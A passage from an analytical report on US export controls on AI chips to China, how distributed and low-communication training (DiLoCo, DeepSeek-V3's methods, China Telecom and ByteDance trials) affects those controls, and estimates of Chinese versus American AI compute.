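US companies may sell the H200 and similar chips to approved Chinese buyers, and the H20 also needs a licence. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips exceed the January limits, so BIS would normally refuse to license them. Data-centre chips below all the thresholds and consumer graphics chips with a TPP below 4,800 need no licence under entry 3A090.

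The latest rule, in force since 19 November 2026, mainly concerns other countries. Morrison Foerster report that it adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because buyers there might pass them on. It also restricts renting overseas chips to Chinese companies.

BIS has approved far more chips than China has received. Exporters asked to sell China 3.4 million Nvidia and AMD chips, and BIS approved more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) dates the approvals to the six months from December 2025 and lists 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu.

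In July 2026, however, the head of BIS told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Beijing was restricting imports to reduce China's dependence on American technology. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent followed in August, but that the companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

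Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that it was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to AsiaOne. The same article cites Reuters reports that several large internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's permission to enter the mainland. The larger figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each. In any case, Beijing's import policy was limiting the supply of H200s at least as much as US law.

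### How DeepSeek-V3 worked around slow connections

DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, is the best-known model trained on chips whose connections Nvidia had slowed to satisfy the 2022 rule. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s in one cluster, with eight chips to a server. According to its technical report, pre-training took 2.66 million chip-hours, or about 54 days.

The model uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. Most of its layers contain 256 expert sub-networks, of which each token uses eight, plus one that every token uses. This design reduces the arithmetic but creates a lot of traffic, because each token's data must travel to whichever chips hold its experts. DeepSeek's engineers dealt with the traffic in several ways:

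- They did without tensor parallelism, the method that depends most on NVLink. They divided the layers into a pipeline of 16 stages instead, and spread the experts in each layer over 64 chips in eight servers.
- They allowed each token to visit experts on at most four servers. Its data crosses the site network once for each server, and NVLink then carries it to the right chips inside. In practice NVLink ran at 160 gigabytes per second in each direction, about three times the speed of the site network.
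- They fed text into the pipeline from both ends and arranged the work so that each chip could calculate with one piece of text while exchanging data about another.
- They set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage the traffic. That is 15 per cent of the units, a real cost in computing power.

The training run was efficient. It took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so each chip performed about 340 trillion useful operations per second, compared with a typical 400 trillion for an H100 with full-speed connections. This comparison somewhat overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, because DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which the chip can process twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. Even so, the slower NVLink did not prevent DeepSeek from training a strong model.

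Much of this engineering would also have helped on H100s, because the tightest bottleneck for the experts' traffic was the site network, which the 2022 rule had not slowed. Avoiding tensor parallelism was a more direct response to the H800's slow NVLink.

#### Why joining distant sites is a different problem

DeepSeek reorganised the traffic within a single site, where every chip had its own 50-gigabyte-per-second connection to the others. Its methods would not have worked between distant sites. Based on the model's published dimensions, each token caused up to about 10 megabytes of traffic between servers, or up to about 630 terabytes for a batch of 63 million tokens. If a tenth of that had to cross between two buildings over a hundred 200-gigabit ports, which together carry 2.5 terabytes per second, the transfer would take 25 seconds, longer than DeepSeek's entire training step of about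 20 seconds.

DiLoCo reduces communication between separate groups of chips, but DeepSeek's problem was the slow NVLink within its cluster. Judging by its layout, the cluster held two complete sets of experts, each on 1,024 chips. A developer could put each half in its own building with a full replica of the model, so that only the gradients, which take up 1.3 terabytes at 16 bits per value, would have to travel between them. Sending them through a single 200-gigabit port would take 54 seconds, which is far too slow for every 20-second step but acceptable once every 100 steps, as DiLoCo allows. Each replica would still run on 1,024 H800s with the same slow NVLink, so the engineers would still need all the techniques they used for DeepSeek-V3.

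DeepSeek-V3 is good evidence that the 2022 limit on connection speed was weak. It is much weaker evidence about limits on computing power, because it was trained on H800s, which had as much computing power as H100s.

### What low-communication training changes

A developer could have used DiLoCo to get around the 2022 rule by making each replica so small that it hardly needed NVLink, but only for small models. With DiLoCo, each parameter takes up 20 bytes of memory, including the optimiser's values and the extra copies that the method needs. An H800 has 80 gigabytes, so one chip could train a model of at most 4 billion parameters without using NVLink. A server of eight chips could hold a replica with 32 billion parameters, but the chips would exchange data over NVLink at every step. A replica of DeepSeek-V3 would need at least 21 servers. These figures leave out the intermediate results of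 training, which would lower the limits. Using thousands of single-chip replicas would also harm the quality of the model.

DiLoCo is even less useful for getting around the present limits, because a chip's TPP is the same whether it works alone, in a large cluster or in a training run across five cities. A developer would need about 13,700 H20s to match the nominal computing power of DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s. DiLoCo could help the developer spread them over several buildings, but they would still have to buy all of the chips.

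One part of the rules does depend on chips being close together. Exporters need a licence for many otherwise unrestricted goods if they know the goods will go into a "supercomputer" in China. BIS defines a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit performance, or 200 of 32-bit performance, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit limit. In its 2023 rule, BIS said it meant thousands of processing cores in one location on a fast network, and that computers joined over long distances through the internet do not count.

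A developer that can train a model on several smaller systems has less need to build a supercomputer in this sense. If it spreads its chips over sites that each stay below the limit, a foreign supplier could sell it parts such as storage equipment without the licence that a supercomputer would require, unless another rule applied. The gap is small for training, because the AI chips themselves need a licence wherever the buyer puts them. It matters more for a developer that uses Chinese chips and imports only the other parts.

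### Proposals to control networking inside servers and memory bandwidth

Kryś and colleagues think their proposed controls on networking inside servers, and on the bandwidth and delay of a chip's memory, could let governments regulate the use of chips for large-scale training more precisely.

The argument for the networking proposal is that DiLoCo does not reduce the data sent between chips within a replica, so slower links there would delay every training step, however many sites the developer used. Suppose the chips in a server calculate for 10 milliseconds and then exchange data for 4 milliseconds at 900 gigabytes per second. At 400 gigabytes per second, the exchange would take 9 milliseconds, lengthening the full cycle from 14 milliseconds to 19. Training a model this way would take about a third longer, and synchronising less often with other replicas would not recover that time.

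But the United States has already tried a limit of this kind, and DeepSeek's engineers largely avoided the delay by rearranging the work. The main flaw in the 2022 rule was that a chip needed a licence only if it reached both limits, so Nvidia could keep all the computing power and give up only some connection speed. If reaching either limit had been enough, the rule would have covered the H800 for its computing power and, with a limit of 600 gigabytes per second, the H20 for its connections. BIS did include a lower tier in the rule for chips that either performed 8 trillion operations per second or had connections of 150 gigabytes per second, but that tier required licences mainly for countries such as Iran and North Korea. Limits on connections are therefore more promising as an addition to limits on computing power than as a replacement.

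Controlling separate networking equipment would also require BIS to change its approach. In 2023 the agency confirmed that it did not intend the chip controls to cover telecommunications equipment, and that a router or switch would fall outside them even if it contained a chip powerful enough to be controlled. A new rule would have to distinguish switches that connect AI chips inside a server or rack from ordinary office switches. The boundary of a "server" has also become less clear, because Nvidia's fastest links now connect 72 chips across a whole rack. Huawei, a Chinese supplier, designs networks as well as chips, so a US rule on networking equipment would do little to slow clusters of Huawei chips.

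Future training methods could weaken such a rule too. Kryś and colleagues list it as an open question whether researchers can cut traffic from tensor and pipeline parallelism as much as DiLoCo cuts traffic from data parallelism. Pluralis has compressed pipeline traffic, but its method works only for models designed for it, and nobody has shown a comparable reduction for tensor parallelism in a large model.

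Memory bandwidth is a stronger candidate, and the April 2025 instruction on the H20 and the January 2026 limits already take it into account. BIS also separately controls high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory beside the processor in an AI chip. This control can slow the production of Chinese AI chips, because Huawei and other designers need this memory and its leading manufacturers are in South Korea and the United States. The control will become less effective as Chinese manufacturers learn to make the memory themselves.

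A limit on memory bandwidth would also slow reinforcement learning on scattered chips, because how fast the chips generate answers depends heavily on memory. But the same limit would affect ordinary commercial services, which also generate text. It would restrict how widely Chinese companies can use AI as well as which models they can train, so it would be less precise than Kryś and colleagues hope.

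## Whether joining sites can make up for a shortage of chips

Distributed training lets Chinese developers train one model on more of their chips, but it does not give them more chips. Recent estimates put the computing power inside China at about a seventh of that inside the United States. The largest Chinese data centres are further behind, with about a fourteenth of the capacity of the largest American one. By joining sites, Chinese developers could close part of the gap in the size of a single training run.

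### How much compute each country has

Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's 8-bit speed by that of an Nvidia H100. Josh You (2026), in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, put the world total at about 20 million in May 2026. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Applying those shares to the world total gives about 14 million H100-equivalents for the United States and 2 million for China.

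*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, gives a similar result for April 2026. Its count also includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

| Source of chips | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign makers | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
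| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

Without the rented chips, the total is about 1.8 million. A companion article from ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users, and also got 2.8 million, though by a rougher method. One reader pointed to a speech in which a Chinese official put the country's AI compute at 1,590 exaflops at the end of 2025. If the official meant 16-bit operations, that is about 1.6 million H100s.

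Smuggling is the most uncertain part of the count for mainland China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million). *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If these were all Blackwell chips, each drawing about 2.7 kilowatts including supporting equipment, they would equal about 1.4 million H100s. Using that figure in ChinaTalk's count would raise the mainland total to more than 2.7 million.

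The highest recent estimate is from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian news article, the institute put China's compute at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in October 2026, including about 1 million rented abroad, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. That leaves about 3.6 million inside China, twice ChinaTalk's figure from six months earlier. Some of the difference may be growth and some may be method. (Harithas's projection of 4.6 million for the end of 2025 counted chips of all kinds, including many far weaker than an H100, so the two figures match only by chance.)

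The institute also estimates that the United States has 16 times as much training compute as China, but that leading Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind. It cites distillation from stronger models as one of the main reasons the lag is so small.

### The largest single sites

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia, for Epoch AI. They used satellite images to count and measure the cooling units, which indicate how much power the computers inside can use. Four buildings had enough cooling for AI chips, and three of them appeared to be running. They then worked out which chips were inside from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and installation. They estimate that the three buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips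 and 8,000 of the older 910B.

Those chips equal about 81,000 H100s in computing power, with a 90 per cent range from 36,000 to 141,000. Horinger has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which has 1.1 million H100-equivalents.

Cottier and Bye searched China's main data-centre regions and found only two other sites, VNET's at Bayin Ulanqab and Huawei's at Wuhu, that are likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. However, Epoch AI's mid-2026 list puts an Alibaba site at Zhangbei at 130,000 H100-equivalents, which is hard to reconcile with that finding. Chinese companies may also be able to use a larger site abroad. Epoch AI lists a data centre at Nusajaya, in the Malaysian state of Johor, at 280,000 H100-equivalents but does not name its user. According to ChinaTalk, the biggest variable in its estimate of rented compute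 is a cluster in Johor that involves ByteDance and Oracle.

The gap between the largest American and Chinese sites is likely to widen. The computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, and the mid-2026 list projects that Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects 141,000 for Horinger at about that time, which would make Hyperion about 26 times as large.

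### Chip production and electricity

China is adding chips much more slowly than the United States and its allies. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much compute as Nvidia in 2026. In the full report, Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million chips, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, and Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Google's supplier Broadcom shipped chips equivalent to 2 million H100s in the third quarter alone, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Huawei accounts for more than three-quarters of the Chinese-made compute in ChinaTalk's count, so including other Chinese makers narrows the gap only slightly.

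High-bandwidth memory is the tightest limit on Huawei's chip output. Epoch AI expects half of Huawei's 2026 chips to use slower memory, and more than a quarter to rely on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory that is running out. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling in ten times China's whole domestic supply in 2028 would raise that to only about 11 per cent.

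Huawei has brought its next chips forward by several quarters, according to *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* (Shilov, 2026). But it also shelved plans to sell chips overseas because it could not meet demand at home, according to *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026).

More money would not quickly solve the chip shortage. *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* (James, 2026) describes a draft plan for a national grid of data centres, with 80 per cent Chinese chips, by about 2028. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $295 billion would pay for 3.7 million H100-equivalents. Huawei would need more than three years to make the Chinese share at its 2026 rate.

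Imports could add compute faster. If the 879,000 chips that BIS has approved for sale to China are all as powerful as the H200, they equal Huawei's 2026 output in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations calculated that three million H200s would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest.

China is in a stronger position on electricity. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, report that its vast expansion of power generation could help it narrow the gap in AI. Less efficient chips use up some of this advantage. Horinger uses about 170 megawatts, or 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, while a large site with Nvidia's Blackwell chips would need about 1.1 kilowatts. Cheap power lets Chinese companies run weaker chips but does not increase their chip supply.

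### How many Chinese sites would match the largest American one

A Chinese developer would need to join 14 sites of Horinger's size to match Colossus 2 if nothing were lost by joining them. It would need more if each eightfold rise in the number of sites multiplied the compute needed by 1.5, the figure Epoch AI drew from Google's experiments with small models.

1. The penalty for n sites is 1.5 raised to the power log₈ n. This equals n^0.195, because ln 1.5 / ln 8 = 0.195.
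2. The sites together do the work of n / n^0.195, or n^0.805, sites without loss.
3. To match Colossus 2, n^0.805 must equal 14, so n = 14^(1/0.805), or about 26.5.

The developer would therefore need 27 sites. Their penalty is about 1.9, so they would have the useful power of just over 14 sites (27 / 1.9). With only 14 sites, the developer would have the useful power of 8.4, or 60 per cent of Colossus 2.

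This penalty may be an overestimate for a frontier model, because it shrank as Google's models grew. If the penalty were 1.35, as Google found for a model with 2.4 billion parameters, the developer would need 22 sites. Both site counts are guesses, because Google tested at most eight replicas.

The table compares the results with the low and high estimates of the compute inside China, 1.8 million and 3.6 million H100-equivalents.

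| Extra compute per eightfold rise in sites | Sites needed | H100-equivalents needed | Share of low estimate | Share of high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 1.1 million | 63% | 32% |
| 1.35 times | 22 | 1.8 million | 99% | 50% |
| 1.5 times | 27 | 2.2 million | 122% | 61% |

Even with no loss from joining sites, matching one American site would take between a third and two-thirds of all the AI chips in mainland China. With the 1.5-fold penalty, China would not have enough chips if the low estimate of its stock is right. The developer also could not build 14 exact copies of Horinger, because they would need about 1.5 million Ascend 910Cs and Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. The developer would have to add Nvidia chips or other Chinese chips.

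Joining 14 sites still makes the largest possible training run 8 to 14 times as large as one site could support, which is a big gain for a developer that already has the chips. The gain stops when the developer runs out of chips to join. Joining every AI chip in mainland China without loss would equal 1.6 to 3.2 copies of Colossus 2, and Chinese companies would have no chips left for anything else.

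By the same calculation, a Chinese developer trying to match Meta's Hyperion in early 2028 would need 26 sites of Horinger's projected size without loss, or 58 with the 1.5-fold penalty. The 58 sites would hold 8.2 million H100-equivalents, but the Institute for Progress expects China to have about 6 million at home by then, leaving out rented chips. This supports Harithas's prediction in the CSIS paper that China could assemble enough smuggled, modified and domestic chips to match the largest American clusters for a while, but that this approach would fail once a leading model required millions of chips.

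### Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design

A company that can pay for enough fibre does not need DiLoCo, so it can avoid DiLoCo's 1.5-fold penalty. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how an American company could join 23 sites using standard data parallelism, with no loss of quality.

Each site would be near an existing gas power plant with 300 to 800 megawatts of spare capacity. The plants lie in the eastern United States, from Illinois to Philadelphia to Georgia, and 4,800 kilometres of fibre would connect the sites in a ring. Together, the sites would have 10 gigawatts of power and about 3.7 million Blackwell chips. In 100 days they could complete a training run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 100 times as large as the run for Grok 4.

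Epoch AI imagined a model with 72 trillion parameters, of which each token uses 4 trillion, trained on 2,000 trillion tokens. It estimated that batches larger than about 1.1 billion tokens would be wasteful. At that batch size, the run would take about 1.8 million steps of just under five seconds each. To add no more than 5 per cent to the training time, the sites would have to synchronise within a quarter of a second at each step.

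A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel 4,800 kilometres of fibre, so distance uses only a tenth of the available time. Bandwidth is the harder requirement. At 16 bits per parameter, this model's gradient is about 1.15 million gigabits, and each link would have to carry 6 million gigabits per second. That is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a large transatlantic cable, but about 120 fibre pairs could carry it.

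The network would cost about $410 million, with $290 million for laying fibre and $120 million for switches. Epoch AI puts the cost of the data centres at $90 billion and the servers at about $150 billion, so the network would add well under 1 per cent to that total. Epoch AI concluded that a company could train one model at dozens of sites thousands of kilometres apart, with a delay of at most five days in a 100-day run.

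A Chinese company could use the same design. Fourteen sites like Horinger would cost about $90 billion by Epoch AI's estimate, and even a network as expensive as the American one would add less than half a per cent to that. The sites would have about an eighth of the American design's computing power, so they would probably train a smaller model and need less bandwidth. A wealthy company with its own fibre could therefore manage with close to 14 sites, while one that relied on slower lines might need 22 or 27. With standard data parallelism, though, a failure at any site would interrupt the whole run.

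### Which country gains more

Epoch AI designed its network to address the difficulty of getting enough power to a single site in the US. Requests to connect a load of more than 200 megawatts to the US grid take over 55 months to process. The head of NextEra, the largest US electricity utility, said that some places could readily supply one gigawatt but that five would "take some work". Utilities also hesitate to build power lines for a single customer that might go bankrupt, and even the strongest US transmission lines carry only 6 to 7 gigawatts over long distances. A developer that spreads a training run over several regions can use spare power in each. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the existing grid could supply another 76 gigawatts to data centres if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year.

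American companies have trained models across several buildings or sites. According to Epoch AI, Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data-centre buildings using data parallelism. In May 2025, Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart. Microsoft plans to connect its large AI data centres, including one in Wisconsin, to train models across distant regions. None of these examples shows that an American company has trained a frontier model over thousands of kilometres.

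Epoch AI expected companies to prefer large single sites as long as they could power them, since using one site simplifies training and lets developers adopt methods that need more communication. That has happened so far. Developers have found enough power at single sites to double the record every seven months, so a lack of power has not yet forced them to rely on distant sites.

Google is the main exception, because it has many medium-sized sites. In mid-June 2026, the Epoch AI list showed 14 Google sites with a total of 1.8 million H100-equivalents, about as much as ChinaTalk found in all of mainland China. The largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000. If Google joined all 14 without loss, its largest training run could be almost six times as large as at Pryor alone. Four of the sites, with a total of about 510,000 H100-equivalents, are close together in and around Omaha, Nebraska,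 so Google could do a much larger run than at Pryor without long-distance links.

Joining sites would narrow the gap between the two countries. Colossus 2, the largest American site, now has 14 times the capacity of Horinger. If each country joined all its chips without loss, the American lead would fall to about seven to one. China would gain more in relative terms because Horinger holds only about 4 per cent of China's compute, while Colossus 2 holds about 8 per cent of America's.

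But individual companies usually train the models, and Chinese companies own much less compute than American ones. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They averaged about 2.2 million H100-equivalents each, more than ChinaTalk estimates all companies in mainland China own combined. Several Chinese companies would have to pool their chips to match one of these American firms, and then agree on whose model to train.

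China's plentiful electricity also gives its companies less reason to scatter new chips. Some Chinese transmission lines carry more than 10 gigawatts, so the grid can more easily supply a very large site. According to one unconfirmed report, Horinger could eventually have 50 buildings. Its first four average about 26,000 H100-equivalents each, and at that rate 50 buildings would hold 1.3 million, more than Colossus 2 has now. Filling them would take about a year and a half of Huawei's production at its 2026 rate. Joining sites therefore helps Chinese developers most with chips that are already scattered, because they can put new chips at one site if they have enough of them.

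### Old and mixed chips

China has an unusually varied collection of chips. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies legally bought about 198,000 A100s, 121,000 A800s, 116,000 H800s and 1.5 million H20s. Their stock also includes smuggled chips and chips from at least ten Chinese makers. A developer would struggle to use all of these in one tightly connected cluster. DiLoCo would let it keep a single type of chip at each site and train one model across the sites.

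This could make older chips useful for longer. The Institute for Progress found that earlier generations were used for frontier training for about four years. By that standard, most of China's A100s are now too old. If they all still work, they and the A800s together equal about 100,000 H100s, more than all of Horinger. They use more electricity per operation than newer chips, but that matters less where power is plentiful. Epoch AI names reusing older hardware as one of the main reasons Google DeepMind and Meta study these methods, so American companies can benefit too, though they need this less because they can buy newer chips.

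The evidence that mixing chips works is still limited. Google tested only two generations of its own chips, on a small model. A Chinese developer would have to combine Nvidia and Huawei chips, which run different software and round numbers differently. Older chips also have less memory, so a site would need more of them to hold a copy of the model. Smuggled chips may be harder to use in large groups, since Nvidia will not repair them.

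The million or so H100-equivalents rented abroad could add more than the old chips. A company can run all the training inside the foreign data centre and control it from Beijing, so the delay on the connection to China wouldn't slow the training. The delay also wouldn't matter much if the company used DiLoCo to join that site to others in China. It is therefore a weak reason to doubt, as ChinaTalk does, that Chinese companies can use these chips for large-scale training. A reader of the ChinaTalk article made a similar point and suggested that limits on sending Chinese users' data abroad were a bigger barrier.

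### Chips needed to serve users

Chinese companies cannot use all their chips for training, because they also need some to answer users' questions. ChinaTalk's estimate from workloads covers both uses and matches its count of chips, which suggests that few chips are idle. If a third of the compute in mainland China were free for one training run, the developer would have between 600,000 and 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Only the higher figure would match Colossus 2, and only if joining the sites lost almost no compute.

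Some of China's chips, such as the H20, are also better at serving users than at training. Half of the chips Huawei will make in 2026 are Ascend 950PRs, which it designed for the first stage of answering a question, when the model processes the user's text. They have less than half the memory bandwidth of an H100. A developer could still use these chips to generate answers for reinforcement learning and save its better chips for pre-training.

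Foreign data centres serve some of the users of Chinese models. In *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, Bresnick (2026) argues that American chips and cloud services are helping these models to spread. When foreign companies run a Chinese model on their own hardware, its developer reaches more users without using its own chips.

A developer could also train on its serving chips when users need them least. All of mainland China keeps the same official time, so demand probably falls at many sites at once overnight. Google's test of Decoupled DiLoCo with part-time chips suggests that this could work if each site can hold a full replica of the model and switch quickly between serving and training.

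## What Chinese developers have done

Chinese telecom companies, universities and AI developers have run training jobs across more than one data centre. The largest published tests used 1,024 chips and 120 to 500 kilometres of fibre, and lost only a few per cent of their speed. Most were trials of networks or software, and none produced a leading model. ByteDance has probably come closest to using several sites for leading models. It runs a production system that can spread reinforcement learning (RL) over two data centres.

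### China Telecom's trials over long fibre lines

China Telecom, a state-owned operator, runs data centres and the fibre between them. Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes the Industry's First 1024-GPUs Distributed Lossless AI Computing Cluster* describes a trial using 1,024 chips over 120 kilometres of installed fibre. The company trained a model with the same design as GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model from 2020. Training ran at more than 95 per cent of single-site speed with either pipeline parallelism or data parallelism.

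*Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training* (Lei, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the same installation, built by China Telecom and Huawei. The paper reports a 3 per cent loss of performance. The installation's software controls how much traffic each server sends and gives priority to the most urgent data. The paper describes the installation as the first production deployment of training across data centres.

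Another trial trained a model with 177 billion parameters over 500 kilometres of fibre, according to Developing Telecoms' *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*. The line connected Tianjin and Beijing, which are neighbouring cities, so the engineers looped it to reach 500 kilometres. A loop has the same delay as a straight line of that length, about 2.5 milliseconds one way. Training ran at 97 to 99 per cent of single-site speed.

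That figure is plausible. At 16 bits per value, the model's gradient is about 2.8 terabits, and the line carried 3.2 terabits per second, so one exchange would take about 0.9 seconds. If the chips were as fast as H100s and each step covered four million tokens, a step would take about 10 seconds. The exchange would add at most 9 per cent to each step, and less if the chips kept calculating while the data travelled.

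Pipeline and data parallelism across sites also produce the same model as training at one site, only more slowly. With these lines, 100 chips at separate sites do the work of 97 to 99 at one site. The comparable figures for DiLoCo were about 76 to 90, based on Google's experiments.

However, the chips depend on the line at every training step. MEA Tech Watch's *China Telecom Deploys 800G/λ and C+L Technologies to Power Distributed Training* reports that losing one of the line's wavelengths cut computing efficiency by more than 40 per cent. A break of more than 100 milliseconds could slow or stop training, so China Telecom added equipment that reroutes the signal within 50 milliseconds. Under DiLoCo, a short break would matter only if it happened during one of the occasional exchanges.

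The trials were also small. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would need about 28 times as many chips if it used H100s. With the same model and batch size, each step would take a twenty-eighth of the time, so the line would have to be 28 times as fast, or about 90 terabits per second. That is far less than in Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt design. China Telecom also has a commercial interest in good results because it sells network capacity.

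### GeoPipe and training on Huawei chips

*GeoPipe* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested pipeline parallelism on Huawei hardware. The team, from Beijing University of Posts and Telecommunications, used 64 Ascend 910B chips, which together have roughly the computing power of 20 to 25 H100s. They spread the chips across three data-centre regions, with links of up to 3.2 terabits per second over 120 kilometres, and used versions of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion and 72 billion parameters. Each eight-chip server held one stage of the pipeline, and tensor parallelism stayed inside the server.

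In an ordinary pipeline, each stage alternates between a forward pass on one piece of text and a backward pass on an earlier piece. A stage next to a slow link often has to wait for the error signal to come back. GeoPipe gives such a stage some extra forward passes at the start, so it has other work to do while it waits. Each extra pass hides a delay equal to the average duration of a forward and a backward pass. If these take 20 and 40 milliseconds, one extra pass hides 30 milliseconds.

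Memory is the limit, because the chip has to store the intermediate results of every forward pass until the matching backward pass. An Ascend 910B has 64 gigabytes, so GeoPipe searches for the fastest combination of text length, batch size and extra passes that fits.

GeoPipe cut the share of time that chips stood idle by up to 78.91 per cent compared with the ordinary schedule, but the time per training step fell by only about 9.1 per cent. If both figures come from the same test, the chips were idle about 11 per cent of the time under the ordinary schedule and a little over 2 per cent under GeoPipe. So even the ordinary schedule worked fairly well over these links.

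The experiment measured speed and did not produce a finished model. It also depended on an optical network that loses no data, which Dai and colleagues consider necessary for efficient training between sites. The experiment is mainly useful as evidence that Huawei's chips and software can run one pipeline across several data centres. Chinese developers may need this because, according to Dai and colleagues, companies that rent out chips often can't supply a large number in one region.

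### Dividing reinforcement learning between data centres

RL is easier to divide because the chips that generate answers need little communication with the chips that update the model. In *StreamRL*, Zhong, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from Peking University and the Chinese AI company StepFun, generated answers on 32 Nvidia H20s in one data centre and trained the model on Nvidia H800s in another, over a dedicated line of 80 gigabits per second. With a 7-billion-parameter model, the setup processed 1.23 to 1.31 times as many answers per unit of hardware cost as H800s alone.

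The gain comes from the chips' different strengths. Zhong and colleagues put the cost of an H800 machine at 2.85 times that of an H20 machine. For the same money, H20s therefore provide about 3.4 times as much memory bandwidth, which usually limits the speed of generating answers, while H800s provide about 2.3 times as much arithmetic capacity, which limits the speed of training.

This division suits China well because Chinese companies legally bought about 1.5 million H20s, by ChinaTalk's estimate. These chips equal only about 224,000 H100s in computing power but about 1.8 million in memory bandwidth. The bandwidth figure overstates their value when a chip works on many answers at once, and many H20s are busy serving users. Still, generating answers can take more than 90 per cent of the time in RL, so chips suited to it can do much of the work in RL.

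Zhong and colleagues report that sending an updated model with 72 billion parameters to the H20s took less than 10 seconds, or under 2 per cent of a training step. At 16 bits per parameter, the transfer would take about 14 seconds over the line, so they may have sent fewer bits, but either delay is small.

The advantage depends on fast memory, which many weak chips lack. *PDD* (Wang, Li et al., 2026) compared chips from five unnamed makers with Nvidia's H100 for answering users' questions. One maker's chip generated text 2.1 times as fast as the H100, while the other four ran at between 3.5 and 56 per cent of the H100's speed. Huawei's Ascend 950PR also has slow memory, so it is a poor substitute for the H20 for answering questions.

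#### ByteDance's production system

*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) describes software that ByteDance uses in production for RL. According to the paper, companies often buy chips in batches and install them in different places, so the best chips for generating answers may not be in the data centre that does the training. The software records which chips hold which version of the model. When a new version is ready, one group of chips in a distant data centre fetches it over the slow link between sites, and the other groups there copy it from that group over their fast local network.

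The team tested this with a 9-billion-parameter model. Sixteen chips in one data centre trained the model and eight in another generated answers, with a connection of 200 gigabits per second for each machine. Under ByteDance's older system, each of four groups of chips fetched its own copy of the model, and every chip waited 7.8 seconds. With TensorHub, the group that fetched the model waited 2.5 seconds and the others waited 0.45 seconds. A full training step took 60 seconds, down from 68. An option to fetch the model in the background cut the first group's wait to about 0.2 seconds.

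ByteDance is one of China's leading developers, so its production use is stronger evidence than a university trial. Ye and colleagues also describe using spare chips in a second data centre as a production need. But the test across data centres was far smaller than ByteDance's largest jobs, and production use of the software does not mean that every run spans two sites.

#### Serving users from several sites

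Chinese developers also divide the work of answering users between data centres. Wang and colleagues, from the company Infinigence and Tsinghua University, process the question at one site and generate most of the answer at another. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, has helped to develop a similar system. The chips at the first site must send their intermediate results to the second. Without reusing stored results from earlier questions, a busy cluster would need a connection of more than 180 gigabits per second, while affordable lines typically carry 10 to 100. Wang and colleagues reuse these results, which cuts the traffic to as little as a tenth.

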